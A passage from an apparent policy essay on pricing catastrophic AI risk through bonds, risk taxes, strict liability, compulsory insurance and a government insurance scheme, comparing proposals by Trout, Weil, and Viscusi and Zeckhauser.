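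Trout concluded that a shortage of assets is not the main reason AI companies take too little care. Overconfidence, competition for a market they expect to be enormous, and rivals' ability to benefit from each other's safety research probably matter more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That is a guess about two people, but it fits the possibility that many developers don't expect a disaster.

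A $20 billion test also tells us little about whether a company could pay for the worst disasters. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. Even Alphabet could not pay that, which means every AI company is judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe.

### Why a refundable bond fails in the extreme case

A government can make sure that some money is available for damages by requiring a company to deposit it in advance and returning it if nothing goes wrong. For example, if a company with $100 million has to post a $40 million bond, the government can collect that $40 million even if the company hides its other assets or moves them abroad.

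| What happens | Company's money without the bond | Company's money with the bond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No disaster | $100 million | $100 million |
| A disaster that society survives | $100 million | $60 million |
| The end of the world | Worthless | Worthless |

The prospect of losing the $40 million bond gives the company a reason to avoid the survivable disaster, much as the Texas bonding rule did for oil drillers. But the bond adds no further reason to avoid the end of the world, because nobody could spend the money afterward.

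Between these extremes, a bond can still work when the courts do not. If a foreign bank holds the deposit and returns it only when inspectors certify that no disaster has occurred, nobody has to sue the company to make it lose the $40 million. An owner who planned to live abroad after one country's courts collapsed would still lose the deposit. The scheme requires only that the bank and the currency survive.

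The company also loses the use of its money while the bank holds it. At 5% interest, a $40 million bond that earns nothing costs $2 million a year, however careful the company is. A regulator could reward care by halving the bond for a safer plant, which would save the company $1 million a year. That saving does not depend on what happens after a disaster, but it is small.

A non-refundable charge on the assessed risk makes the saving from reducing that risk much larger. A company with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm would owe $2 billion. Cutting that chance to 0.1% would save it $1 billion, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on the improvement, even if it did not believe the disaster could happen and even if nobody would survive one. The company pays while the courts are still working, and the government can refuse permission to start until the company has paid.

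### Strict liability with a risk tax

Viscusi and Zeckhauser combine a charge of this kind with ordinary liability. They designed their plan mainly for deepwater drilling and nuclear power, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One lead company would be strictly liable for all the damage, so it would have to pay even if it had been careful. It could then arrange for its contractors to reimburse part of the cost.

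The company would have to prove that it had enough assets or insurance to pay for most disasters. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest starting with the cost of the industry's worst accident so far. For drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, that meant $20 billion, the size of the fund BP set up after the spill. When they wrote, regulators typically asked offshore drillers to show between $10 million and $35 million. A higher requirement would exclude small companies, including some efficient ones, but it would also exclude companies with little to lose.

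The company would pay a tax equal to the expected damage beyond those funds. Viscusi and Zeckhauser see no need for punitive damages in these cases, because a company that causes a large oil spill is certain to be caught.

One proposal would tax oil drillers in advance for the expected damage beyond what they could pay. Its proponents doubt that government officials could calculate the tax well, so they suggest an auction. Other oil companies or insurers would bid the fee they would accept to cover 5% of any damage above the driller's own funds, and the driller's total charge would be 20 times the lowest bid. Suppose a driller with $20 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $60 billion spill. The expected excess damage is $40 million a year, and a 5% share of it is $2 million. If the lowest bid is $2 million, the driller pays $40 million a year, with $2 million going to the bidder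 and $38 million to the government.

The auction would fail for a disaster that destroyed the courts, although it is a sensible way to price an oil spill, where the winning bidder would have to pay its share afterwards. Suppose a pathogen laboratory has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm and ending organized government everywhere. The expected harm is $100 billion. But a bidder, like the laboratory, would discount a later payment that nobody could collect. It could therefore offer to cover its 5% share for almost nothing, and the tax would also be almost nothing. A government would have to set the tax on such risks in some other way.

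### Compulsory insurance

An insurance premium is also paid in advance, and it depends on the insurer's view of the risk, so a developer who is sure that its system is safe still has to persuade the insurer. Weil would require more coverage for AI systems with more dangerous abilities. He would bar deployment by any developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough money to cover itself. In February 2026 he was still presenting compulsory insurance, strict liability and near-miss damages as a single framework, according to an event listing from Harvard College (2026).

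Nuclear power offers a precedent. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how American nuclear insurers employ specialist engineers, inspect plants and share their recommendations with the operators. An industry body that also inspects plants once told a utility's board and the federal regulator that the utility's two top executives had ignored warnings, and both were dismissed as a result.

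Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would be strictly liable up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves. He thinks a limit much higher than about $200 billion would make them only slightly more careful and would mostly reduce their activity. Weil rejects the nuclear model's limit on liability. He argues that a limit makes sense for compensating victims but leaves developers with no reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

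In his December 2025 paper, Trout favors requiring insurance only for the few most advanced developers, and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of coverage and could not get it from an insurance company it owned, since such a company would do little to restrain its owner.

Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover catastrophic losses. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of coverage, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, and expects coverage to be unavailable much beyond $500 million. Governments could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers provide joint coverage if the developers did not. Members would have a reason to watch each other, because one member's accident would cost them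 all.

Rival developers could also share any liability beyond the insured amount. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes such a plan and notes that it could supplement catastrophe insurance. The plan would make more money available after a disaster, but somebody would still have to collect it then.

An insurer charges only for what it expects to pay. If it sells $2 billion of coverage against a disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening, its expected cost is $2 million, whether the disaster would do $3 billion or $100 trillion in damage. If the disaster would also destroy the insurer, the insurer expects to pay nothing. Trout accepts that nobody can commercially insure against human extinction, but expects precautions against smaller AI catastrophes to reduce that risk too. Compulsory insurance, like Weil's damages, therefore helps prevent the worst outcome only if that outcome shares causes with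 survivable accidents.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that stricter liability could also hurt the people it is supposed to protect, because it could raise their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth to them.

### Government as insurer of last resort

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a compulsory government programme for risks that no private insurer could cover. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would promise to cover the damage from a disaster. Trout concedes that a government could not pay after an existential catastrophe either. For those risks the programme is a tax rather than insurance, but the fee can still make developers more careful because they pay it beforehand.

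The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. It would reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts call a risk high, but the group expected only 15% to do so, those who called it high are rewarded. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

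Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's own answers when calculating its fee and ensuring that most of the people surveyed are independent. A developer might then exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees, so the independent experts would have to outweigh those answers too.

The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add the most to projects that several developers support. Under the matching rule Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government provides $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. This encourages developers to fund research that would benefit all of them.

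The fee's effect on safety depends on its basis as well as its size. Trout criticizes the fees that the US government once charged nuclear operators because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. But he recommends basing the AI fee on the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. If careful and careless developers paid the same fee for the same amount of computing, the fee would encourage them to build smaller systems but not to make them safer.

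Weil raised this objection to AI taxes in general when he spoke to AXRP. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a carbon tax can charge by the ton, but two AI systems of the same size can pose very different risks. To avoid this problem, the survey would have to estimate the risk from each developer's system.

### Who would assess the risk

A company that cuts the chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% pays a lower charge only if the assessor detects the improvement. If the assessor detects it half the time, the expected saving falls from $1 billion to $500 million.

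Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event differ by much more than a factor of two. Lawfare reports a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate was 5%, while a tenth of them put it at 25% or more. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50%. These estimates concern AI as a whole, but a charge would need an estimate for a single system, for which there is even less evidence.

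The assessor also has to put a price on the harm, and Wiener priced human extinction at 70 times Posner's minimum. A company that created a one in a million chance of extinction would owe $600 million on Posner's figure and $42 billion on Wiener's. Most companies could not pay the larger charge, so it would effectively ban them from taking the risk.

Insurers have a mixed record with rare disasters. Trout finds in a December 2025 paper that they have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, because they knew what could go wrong despite having few cases to study. They did badly with terrorism before the attacks of September 2001, and with business closures before COVID-19, because they had not considered such losses. A new technology could produce both kinds of risk. Surveying experts and rewarding honest answers would not solve this, because honest answers can still repeat a mistake that most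 experts share.

If the assessor overestimates every risk tenfold, the company in the $1 trillion example would spend up to $10 billion on a risk reduction worth $1 billion, or abandon a project that may be worth having. If the assessor underestimates every risk tenfold, the company would still save $100 million by halving the danger. That saving is far too small, but it is larger than the saving under a penalty the company expected never to pay.

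Weil argues that every policy against catastrophe depends on some estimate of the risk, even if unwritten. He also thinks a government needs to know less to impose liability than to write detailed safety rules, because it must know the size of the risk but not how to reduce it. A charge that rewards precautions loses some of that advantage, because the assessor has to know how much each precaution helps. A safety rule sometimes requires less knowledge than such a charge. For example, an inspector can require sealed rooms in a pathogen laboratory without knowing whether they cut the risk of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%, provided they are clearly worth their cost.

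The companies that would pay the charge have much of the best information. A government could require them to hand over their test results and accident reports, and prosecute anyone who hid or falsified them. Prosecutors could act before any disaster and would have to prove only the concealment or falsification, not the size of the risk.
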